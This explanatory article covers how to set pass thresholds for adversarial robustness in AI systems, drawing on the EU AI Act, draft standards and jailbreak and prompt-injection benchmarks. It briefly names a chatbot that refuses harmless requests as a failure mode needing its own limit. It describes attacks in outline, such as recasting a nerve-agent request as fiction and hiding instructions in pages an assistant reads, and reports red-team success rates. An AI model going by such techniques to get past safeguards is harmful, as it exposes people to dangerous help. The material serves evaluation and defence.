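# How to set pass thresholds for adversarial robustness: achievable performance and acceptable risk

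## What a pass threshold is, and what the rules require

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. It differs from ordinary reliability, which concerns conditions that arise by chance, such as fog hiding a road sign. Fog doesn't become more common because it causes errors, but an attacker can keep designing and testing stickers until one makes a camera misread the sign.

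A pass threshold for adversarial robustness is the minimum performance a system must achieve under adversarial attack before someone certifies, approves or releases it. No known system resists every attack, so whoever sets the threshold must decide how much failure to accept.

*Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its illustration is artificial noise that misleads image recognition. Image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, are the standard example of systems attacked this way. To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, each between 0 and 255. An attacker who can see inside the classifier can work out whether raising or lowering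 each number slightly makes the correct label less likely, and can then change all the numbers at once by a few steps. A person looking at an altered picture of a stop sign still plainly sees a stop sign, but the classifier may now label it a speed limit sign.

Attackers usually target large language models with text. Developers give these models safeguards, which are measures to stop them from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for abuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. For example, a model that refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent may comply if the request is rewritten as a scene from a novel. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after small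 changes of wording or format that kept the meaning the same. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on another person's behalf, which CEN and CENELEC call indirect prompt injection.

### The four parts of a threshold

A usable pass threshold has four parts: a measure, an attack budget, a limit and a statistical confidence. "The system must be 95% robust" can't be tested because it doesn't specify all four. The table gives the four parts for the two examples, using illustrative figures.

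| Part | Road-sign classifier | Chatbot safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack | Share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a usable answer |
| Attack budget | Each pixel value may move by at most 8 steps out of 255; the attacker knows the model's internals | 50 attempts per request; the attacker sees only the replies |
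| Limit | At least 70% | At most 1% |
| Statistical confidence | 95% | 95% |

The other rows can matter more than the third, which is the only one most people think of when they hear "threshold". For instance, if the measure is an average over all road signs, a classifier can pass while failing on nearly every stop sign.

The attack budget is the limit on the assumed attacker's effort. It is part of the threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Small changes in the budget can change results a lot. If a safeguard fails on 5% of rewordings, an attacker with one attempt succeeds 5% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that each rewording is an independent draw, an attacker with twenty attempts at the same request has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A developer and a critic can therefore quote very different figures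 for the same safeguard and both be correct.

A threshold should include a statistical confidence level because a test covers only a sample of possible requests. Without one, a developer could pass by testing fewer requests. If a tester tries attacks on 50 randomly chosen harmful requests and none succeeds, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, because a system with that rate would show no successes in about one of every 20 such tests. To support a limit of 1% at the same confidence level, the tester needs roughly 300 requests with no successes.

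### Two ways to arrive at the number

A performance-based threshold reflects what existing systems or defences achieve. Someone tests the best current systems against a common attack and sets the threshold at their results, or a little below. For a risk-based threshold, the responsible body decides how much harm is acceptable, estimates how often people will attack and how much harm successful attacks will do, and calculates the highest failure rate that keeps harm within that limit.

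The two can disagree badly, as a case with invented numbers shows. Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, and one success in 1,000 leads to somebody being hurt. The responsible body will tolerate one such injury in ten years, or 0.1 a year. The attack success rate per attempt can then be at most

0.1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1%.

Suppose the best existing safeguards let through 2% of attempts. The risk-based threshold of 1% would then fail every existing system. A performance-based threshold of 2% would pass the best one, but would allow an expected one injury every five years.

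The results are reversed if the same safeguards protect a chatbot whose worst failure is a rude poem. If the body accepts 1,000 rude poems a year from the same 10,000 attempts, the risk-based limit is 10%. A system that lets through 5% of attempts then passes on risk but fails on performance, although that failure matters little.

A threshold based on current performance uses measurements of what systems already achieve, so it is attainable. But it isn't tied to harm, and if every system on the market is weak, the threshold will be weak too. A threshold based on acceptable risk is tied to harm, but it depends on estimates of how often people will attempt attacks and how serious the consequences would be, and each estimate could be off by a factor of ten. It also depends on a value judgement that someone must take responsibility for.

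Established safety practice leans towards the risk-based method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence. Planners set the criteria for acceptable risk, analysts estimate likelihood and consequences, evaluators compare the estimate with the criteria, and mitigation continues until the risk is acceptable. According to the paper, most risk management standards specific to AI predate today's general-purpose models, and there are unsolved problems both in setting the criteria and in deciding whether to accept a risk.

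### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, draws on both methods. Its robustness requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

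Article 15, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their life. The article uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do. Its fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), come under cybersecurity in the fifth paragraph, which calls for solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This difference in wording suggests that the standard for deliberate attacks depends more on potential harm than on what engineers can achieve.

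Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the lawmakers evidently knew that these were missing.

Article 8, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, explicitly makes current performance relevant. Providers must meet the requirements "taking into account" the system's purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The next sentence requires them to take the risk management system into account as well, with no ranking between the two. "Generally acknowledged" presumably means practice that the field accepts, rather than the single best published result. If so, it is still unclear which systems a provider should compare its own with.

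Article 9, in the European Commission's text, requires that the residual risk after the provider's protective measures "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider judges first, and Levy and Perl, citing the legal scholar Ebers, note that providers largely certify themselves. Two other provisions in the article tie the requirement to achievable performance. Providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", and the third paragraph limits the article to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate.

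Those phrases can be read in two ways when a system's best available defence is still not good enough. On the first reading, if the risk that remains after every feasible measure is unacceptable, the provider has not complied and may not sell the system. On the second, Article 9 does not cover a weakness that nobody can reasonably mitigate. The first reading fits the article's purpose better, though a provider's lawyer could argue the second. Even on the second reading, Article 9 would often still apply, because a warning to the buyer would count as mitigation through information.

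Article 9 also comes close to defining a pass threshold. Its eighth paragraph requires testing "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider still chooses the pass mark, but "prior defined" should stop it from doing so after seeing the results.

In July 2026 EU lawmakers went further for one kind of misuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, the law's explanatory preamble, safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and also demonstrably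 prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider that installs the best available filters therefore meets only the first condition. The recital gives no figure for "sufficiently", but it does contain a rough attack budget. The provider must account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", which seems to include clever prompting but not retraining the model.

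The same is true of Articles 8, 9 and 15. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to turn the Act into automatic checks that block a software release. They write that "appropriate levels" supplies no number, so any pass/fail check has to invent one; theirs combines the provider's own documented baseline with a state-of-the-art minimum. Levy and Perl find no number in any major framework they examine, in the United States, China or Europe, and propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability. The legal article *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers "conceptual tests" for appropriate and state-of-the-art mitigation. These may help a court, but an engineer cannot use them to decide whether a 2% failure probability is low enough.

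Leaving the number out of the Act is reasonable because the Act covers both hiring software and medical devices, and a single limit with no measure or attack budget attached would be meaningless across such a range. However, this lets two providers of the same kind of product pick different numbers and both call theirs appropriate.

### When the rules apply, and the missing standards

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. They cited delays to technical standards and national authorities. Commentary from before the change, including Paul and Nandy's paper, gives August 2026. Under a grace period, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the cut-off date can keep supplying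 identical units without new certification until it significantly changes the design. Some systems will therefore stay in use for years without ever undergoing an Article 15 test.

The EU normally leaves this sort of technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming its product meets the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard against the Act and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

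The European Commission asked for separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In July 2026, Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) were still drafts. The major European projects it listed included one on the accuracy of computer vision, but none had a title on robustness. An overview from the Council of the European Union includes cybersecurity among the "foundational" standards, but also lists nothing with robustness in its name. This gap matters less for deliberate attacks, because the Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue and the cybersecurity draft covers them.

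That draft, which went to national members for comment in May 2026, uses both methods. CEN and CENELEC include a clause on risk acceptance and another on acceptance criteria for tests, and they promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with several other headings, so there is little room to set limits for each system. The introduction emphasizes what is achievable. In it, CEN and CENELEC accept that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, aim for mitigation "in line with the state of the art", and allow a provider to substitute other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

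The risk management draft matters just as much for a risk-based threshold, because it is the natural place to explain what "acceptable" means. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went out for comment in May, and the German standards institute set 11 November 2026 as the closing date for its own public enquiry (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). To save time on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already decided to skip the formal vote whenever this comment stage ends positively. Comments from that stage then go into the next version, so an objection to a weak acceptance clause may not change the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these organisations work. If the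 statute gives no number, the people who draft the standard may end up choosing it or deciding who does.

Under the July 2026 amendments, a high-risk system counts as satisfying the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't set a numerical threshold either. It requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity based on the risks.

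### General-purpose models: the developer writes the criteria

A different part of the AI Act covers large language models, and the most important document for them is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, though a developer may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

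Each signatory to the Code must state in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and must justify the method. For the risks the Code specifies, which include help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The signatory then judges each risk, and the overall risk, with a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later gains in capability and the chance that people get around the safeguards. If the result is unacceptable, the signatory may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

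This requires more than Article 9 does, since the developer has to write down its criteria and act on them. But the required tiers are based on capability, not robustness. A developer can define precisely when its model would give real help to someone building a weapon, and still have no figure for how often a jailbreak may succeed once the model has passed that point. The Code does require safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, but it lets the developer decide what counts as sufficient.

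### The United States

American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law will require the same from 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time and, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three sets a robustness figure. California's law comes nearest to a risk criterion because it defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a risk-based threshold also needs a limit on how likely such an incident may be before a developer has to hold a model back, and the law doesn't set one.

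At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works. If the testers apply a pass threshold for resistance to attack, they have not made it public.

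## Choosing what to measure and how strong an attacker to assume

A regulator or developer might require that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, but the same system can meet that limit or miss it badly depending on where it is attacked, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are running. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

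Whoever sets the threshold should choose the measure and the assumed strength of the attacker before choosing the percentage. The right way to express the attack budget depends on the measure, and each common measure leaves something out.

### Accuracy under small changes to an image

The usual measure for image classifiers is robust accuracy with a size limit on the attacker's changes, as in the road-sign example. It is based on the worst case around each image instead of a typical one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses this measure, which lets people compare classifiers on equal terms.

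Nobody can try every permitted change, and computing the exact figure is impractical for large models. Testers therefore run strong attacks and count the images on which the attacks fail. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed on more images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

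The customary size limit is 8/255, the same 8 steps per pixel value as in the road-sign example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is an influential early example of its use, though perhaps not the first. The paper tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its best-known model labelled 87.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the hardest attack tried on it. The limit was meant to keep the altered picture looking like the original, but the paper gives no reason for choosing 8 over 6 or 12. For handwritten digits, the paper uses a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 steps out of 255.

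Three years later, Croce and colleagues set the standard limits for a leaderboard at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They said they used limits "established in the literature", which researchers had chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

Even the condition that the true label stays the same doesn't always hold. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of pictures attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy levels off near 90%. A 95% pass threshold at this budget would fail a classifier that matched human accuracy, because passing would require agreeing with some labels that have become wrong.

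The more serious problem is that no real attacker works under this limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past copyright filters, because their viewers don't mind. The size limit is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but changes many pixel values by far more than 8 steps.

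Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. That is a fair defence of using a budget of 8/255 to compare classifiers, but it doesn't justify using that budget in a pass threshold for road signs. The budget for road signs should come from what a vandal could do to a sign with ordinary tools in a few minutes.

### Certified radius

Attack tests can only show that nobody has broken the system so far. Certification methods instead prove that no change within a certain distance of an input can alter the classifier's answer. That distance is called the certified radius.

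Randomised smoothing is the certification method that adapts most easily to different classifiers. The operator makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them all and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't swing the vote. The radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious (low) estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautious (high) estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is about 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

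The certified radius of 0.64 limits the combined change to the picture (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), while the 8/255 budget limits the change to each value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally leaves the certified region at about 3/255 per value. The radius therefore doesn't cover every change that the budget allows.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. It doesn't show whether the current label is right or whether someone has already tampered with the input. Researchers in a laboratory know the right label, but the operator of a deployed system usually doesn't. An image that an attacker has pushed well into the wrong class can also get a certificate.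 Even a useless classifier that gives every input the same label gets a certificate for all of them.

They also point out that a certificate covers one kind of change, so a classifier certified against small pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture. They worry that attackers who can see the certificates will learn where not to search, and that customers who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop other protections.

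Cullen and colleagues concede that partial protection is better than none, but they expect "security theatre" to be the more likely result. They offer no measurements to show that certificates make people careless, so that part of their case is a prediction.

Someone setting a pass threshold has a better reply. The tester knows the right labels before release, so they can measure the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies out to the required radius. No attack that starts from one of those images and stays within the radius can change the answer, even if it is invented years later. The useless classifier in the example would fail this test because most of its labels are wrong. The paper's main argument applies to certificates for single live inputs of unknown origin, and is much weaker here.

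The proof holds only for attackers who keep to the budget, so other kinds of change remain a concern, as they do with 8/255. Certificates also tend to understate robustness, often by a lot according to Croce and colleagues, so a threshold based on them may reject systems that would have resisted attacks well.

### Success per attempt and success within k attempts

Text has no good equivalent of pixel distance, since a reworded request can mean the same thing as the original and share hardly any words with it. Testers of language models therefore report an attack success rate. This can mean either the share of individual attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the second form as common. The second rate is often much higher than the first for the same model and attack.

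Both figures depend on the grader, the person or system that decides whether an answer is harmful. Graders define success differently and make mistakes at different rates, so a developer could go from failing to passing by changing only the grader. The threshold should therefore specify the grader as well as the budget.

The rate per attempt is useful for predicting the total number of successes in a large volume of traffic. It is a poor guide to what one persistent person can do, as the earlier case of twenty rewordings showed. In general, if independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

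1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. At p = 1%, the chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. To keep the chance of success within 100 attempts down to 1%, the rate per attempt must be about 0.01%, a hundred times stricter than the limit that seemed to be on offer.

Attempts are rarely independent, and when they aren't, the formula's result can be too high or too low. It is too high when requests differ in difficulty and the tester uses their average success rate. Suppose one request in 100 always gets a harmful answer and the other 99 never do. The average rate is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of breaking each request within 100 attempts, but the attacker still breaks only 1% of the requests.

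Real systems fall between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a model in which each request has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then

Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) ÷ [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which is far slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average success rate per attempt is again 1%, but 100 attempts break about 22% of requests.

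The simple formula also overestimates the attacker's success rate when attempts resemble one another, because an attack that has just failed will probably fail again with minor changes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results consistent with this. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high.

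However, a formula based on the first attempt underestimates the chance of success when attackers learn. An attacker may read each refusal and adjust the next attempt, or find something that works on one request and reuse it on others. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it lets a weak system through, while overestimating may keep a decent system off the market.

Measuring success within k attempts directly, with testers who may adapt, is therefore better than calculating it from a single-attempt rate. The value of k should come from the deployment. If account monitoring cuts people off after about 20 suspicious requests and a determined attacker can open ten accounts, k is about 200. Without a cutoff, any assumed k could be too low.

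Testers can also count a request as broken only when all k attempts succeed, a rule examined in *The Great Pretender* (2026). An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but succeeds all ten times only about 35% of the time. The stricter count makes sense for harms that require reliable help, where the attacker can't tell a bad answer from a good one and so can't just ask again, but in other cases it overstates the system's robustness.

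### Effort: points, hours, money and computation

An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually get past any safeguard that fails at random, however rarely. Strong safeguards still differ from weak ones in how much time, effort or money an attacker needs to get past them. Conventional security has measured systems this way for decades, and it expresses the results in those terms rather than as a percentage.

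The Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, rates attacks by "attack potential". Under its evaluation manual, evaluators score each attack on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. An attack that a layman can carry out in less than a day, with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, scores zero. Requiring an expert adds 6 points, and requiring more than six months of work adds 19. A product counts as resistant to a "basic" attacker if every workable attack against it scores at least 10 points, and to a "high" one if every workable attack scores at least 25.

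The pass threshold is then a minimum score for the resources a successful attack requires. To calculate the score, evaluators must specify all of those resources, including expertise and inside knowledge, which a count of attempts leaves out. But the points are set by convention rather than measured, and the score can drop sharply as soon as someone finds a shortcut.

For language models, the nearest equivalent so far is the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert at the institute, a government body that tests leading models, took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and just over 7 hours in the second. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has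 tested, so all of them would have failed a threshold of "no universal jailbreak", and a success rate after unlimited effort would not have distinguished between them. These figures are from 2025, and both attacks and safeguards may have improved since.

Seven hours is a large gain over 10 minutes but a small obstacle by the standards of conventional security. On the Common Criteria's general scale, the slower jailbreak would score roughly 6 to 8 points, with 6 for requiring an expert and almost nothing for the other factors. A product needs 10 to count as resistant to even a basic attacker. The comparison is rough because the scale wasn't designed for chatbots, but it suggests how far safeguards would have to improve to satisfy a certifier of, say, payment hardware.

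In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the skill of one team on one occasion, and on the type of harm. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. The metric also combines the effort of finding a weakness with the effort of using it. The expert broke the first model so quickly because its vulnerability was already public. After someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker needs minutes, even if finding it took weeks. Evaluators who apply the Common Criteria to smart cards score finding and using a weakness separately, and a threshold for chatbots could do the same.

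Testers can express effort in money instead of hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of a universal jailbreak at $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. A dollar figure can combine staff time, computing and access fees, but it goes out of date as prices fall.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attacker's effort in computation, which doesn't depend on prices or hardware. They compare two hypothetical models, one that complies with a harmful request at once and one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. To capture this difference, they add up the arithmetic operations used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the automated judge that checks each answer.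 They then plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average computation spent, and summarize the result as the computation at which half of the requests have succeeded.

One study ran three kinds of attack on ten open models, with up to ten queries per request. For one model tested in three sizes, the cost of succeeding on half the requests rose twentyfold from the smallest to the largest for an expensive attack that uses the model's internals, but less than threefold for a cheap attack that uses ready-made templates. An attacker would choose the cheap attack, so a threshold based only on the expensive one would reward a defence that hardly matters. In another pair of models, extra safety training slightly raised the cost of the template attack but greatly reduced the cost of the expensive one. The cost of breaking the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between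 types of harm.

In the paper, the compute-intensive attack took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most three minutes each. A twentyfold increase in so little compute would not deter an attacker, so a threshold needs to specify an absolute amount that the feared attacker would struggle to obtain. The halfway point is also far too late for severe harms, where the compute needed for the first success matters more. Ehghaghi and colleagues also note that they tested no attacks tailored to the defences and no large commercial models, and that they counted all successes as equally harmful.

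### Matching the measure to the harm

The choice becomes easier if the responsible body first describes how a successful attack would lead to harm, and especially how that harm grows with the number of successful attacks.

| Harm feared | Measure that fits | Budget to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Many small harms, such as insults or spam | Success rate per attempt | The mix of attempts expected in real traffic |
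| One success does the damage, such as an assistant leaking a password | Success within k attempts | Attempts possible before someone notices, for each place where the assistant reads outside text |
| A long project that needs help at many steps, such as making a weapon | Effort to find a universal jailbreak | The attacker's skill, time, money and access to published jailbreaks |
| A physical object altered to fool a camera, such as a road sign | Accuracy under changes a person could really make, reported for the worst-affected type of object | Tools, time and the need to avoid notice |

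For insults and spam, twice as many successes do about twice the harm, so an average success rate is enough. For a leaked password, the second success adds little harm to the first, so an average obscures what matters, which is whether any attempt succeeds. Someone making a weapon will come back with dozens of questions over months. Ten hours spent on a jailbreak is a small part of that project, though it would deter nearly everyone who is merely curious. A threshold measured in hours of attacker effort therefore has to be long compared with the project it is meant to obstruct.

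Evaluators should assume the strongest attacker who would realistically try to cause the harm. Pranksters have little money or patience, but a criminal group that expects to earn $100,000 from an attack can afford to spend much of that on it. It is safest to assume, as security engineers normally do, that attackers know how the safeguards work, because such details leak and the safeguards may stay in use for years.

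The budget should also include what attackers can spend on improving their own tools. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that 8 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor improved an AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. If an attacker can download and modify the model, a test of the unmodified version understates what they can do.

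One measure often isn't enough. A chatbot could have a very low attack success rate per attempt and still have a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum, so a developer worried about weapons needs limits on both. The developer also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would meet the first two. If the responsible body can't agree on a single attempt budget, it can set limits at several, such as 1% within 10 attempts and 5% within 1,000. A safeguard that holds up only against attackers who make few attempts will then fail at the larger budget.

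## Deriving the threshold from what the best systems achieve

Once the responsible body has chosen a measure and an attack budget, it can test existing systems and set the threshold from their results. It has to decide which systems to compare, how to test them, which position in the results sets the threshold, and how often to update it. Any of these decisions can change the threshold severalfold.

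Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security firm's tests, lists the chance that a single attack attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The following figures from November 2026, for three of the newest models, give an idea of the range.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
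| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If the pass mark for chemical weapons were the best result (1.4%), two of these three models would fail. At the median (2.3%), only Gemini 4 Neon would fail, and at the weakest result (5.7%), all three would pass. A regulator could describe any of these numbers as the state of the art.

### Choosing the systems, the test and the pass mark

The comparison group should contain systems that do the same job and face the same attackers as the system under review. The choice of systems matters most when the pass mark is the group's median. If a regulator added two weak models with failure rates of 11% to the three in the table, the median for chemical weapons would rise from 2.3% to 5.7%, and Gemini 4 Neon would pass without any change to its safeguards, while the best result would stay at 1.4%. Two of the three models in the table come from OpenAI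 and probably share some safeguards, so the median of the three mostly reflects one company's practice. Counting each developer once would avoid this.

It is harder to decide whether research prototypes should count. A defence that does well in a paper may slow a product down or make it refuse too many harmless questions, and "achievable" ought to mean achievable in a product people would still use. Excluding prototypes keeps the threshold attainable, but it also means that a known defence can't raise the threshold until companies choose to adopt it.

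The tester then has to run the same test on every system. Developers' own figures can't be compared, because each developer picks its own attacks, grader and settings. The tester should run each system with the settings its customers get. The test requests should stay private, as Gray Swan's do, so that nobody can train a model on them. The tester should also limit retakes, since a developer that can repeat the test freely may eventually pass by luck.

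The attackers need to be comparable too. Gray Swan ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break about two dozen models. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. If those participants had concentrated on one model, it would have looked weaker than it was.

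A pass mark set at the best result can be too strict, because the best result may be partly luck. Suppose 20 systems all have a true attack success rate of 2%, and a tester makes 500 attempts on each. The expected count is 10 successes per system, but the lowest count among the 20 will typically be about 5, or 1%. If the pass mark is then 1%, each system, including the one that set it, has only about a 7% chance of passing a repeat of the test. The tester can avoid this problem by testing the best system again with fresh requests and using the second result. A median is less affected by luck, but it fails roughly half the group however good the group is. That may be acceptable for a grade, but it is hard to defend as a condition for being on the market.

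The pass mark also needs a schedule for updates, because systems improve and a threshold that was once demanding becomes easy to meet. But attacks improve too, so a threshold tied to current performance can loosen as well as tighten. If a new attack raised the best system's failure rate from 1% to 10%, an automatic update would make the pass mark ten times more lenient just as the risk increased. If the body setting the threshold wants it only to tighten, it has to write that into the rules and accept that at times no system on the market may pass.

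### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, grades each system against a chosen reference system. Its AILuminate benchmarks count the responses that break their safety rules and convert that count into one of five grades.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
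| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which MLCommons calls its "current ideal goal". The other grades shift whenever MLCommons changes the reference.

The AILuminate safety benchmark, which covers hazardous requests without jailbreaks, has reached version 1.0, but the jailbreak benchmark is still a draft. MLCommons presented version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* and planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026 it still listed version 0.5 as the draft release.

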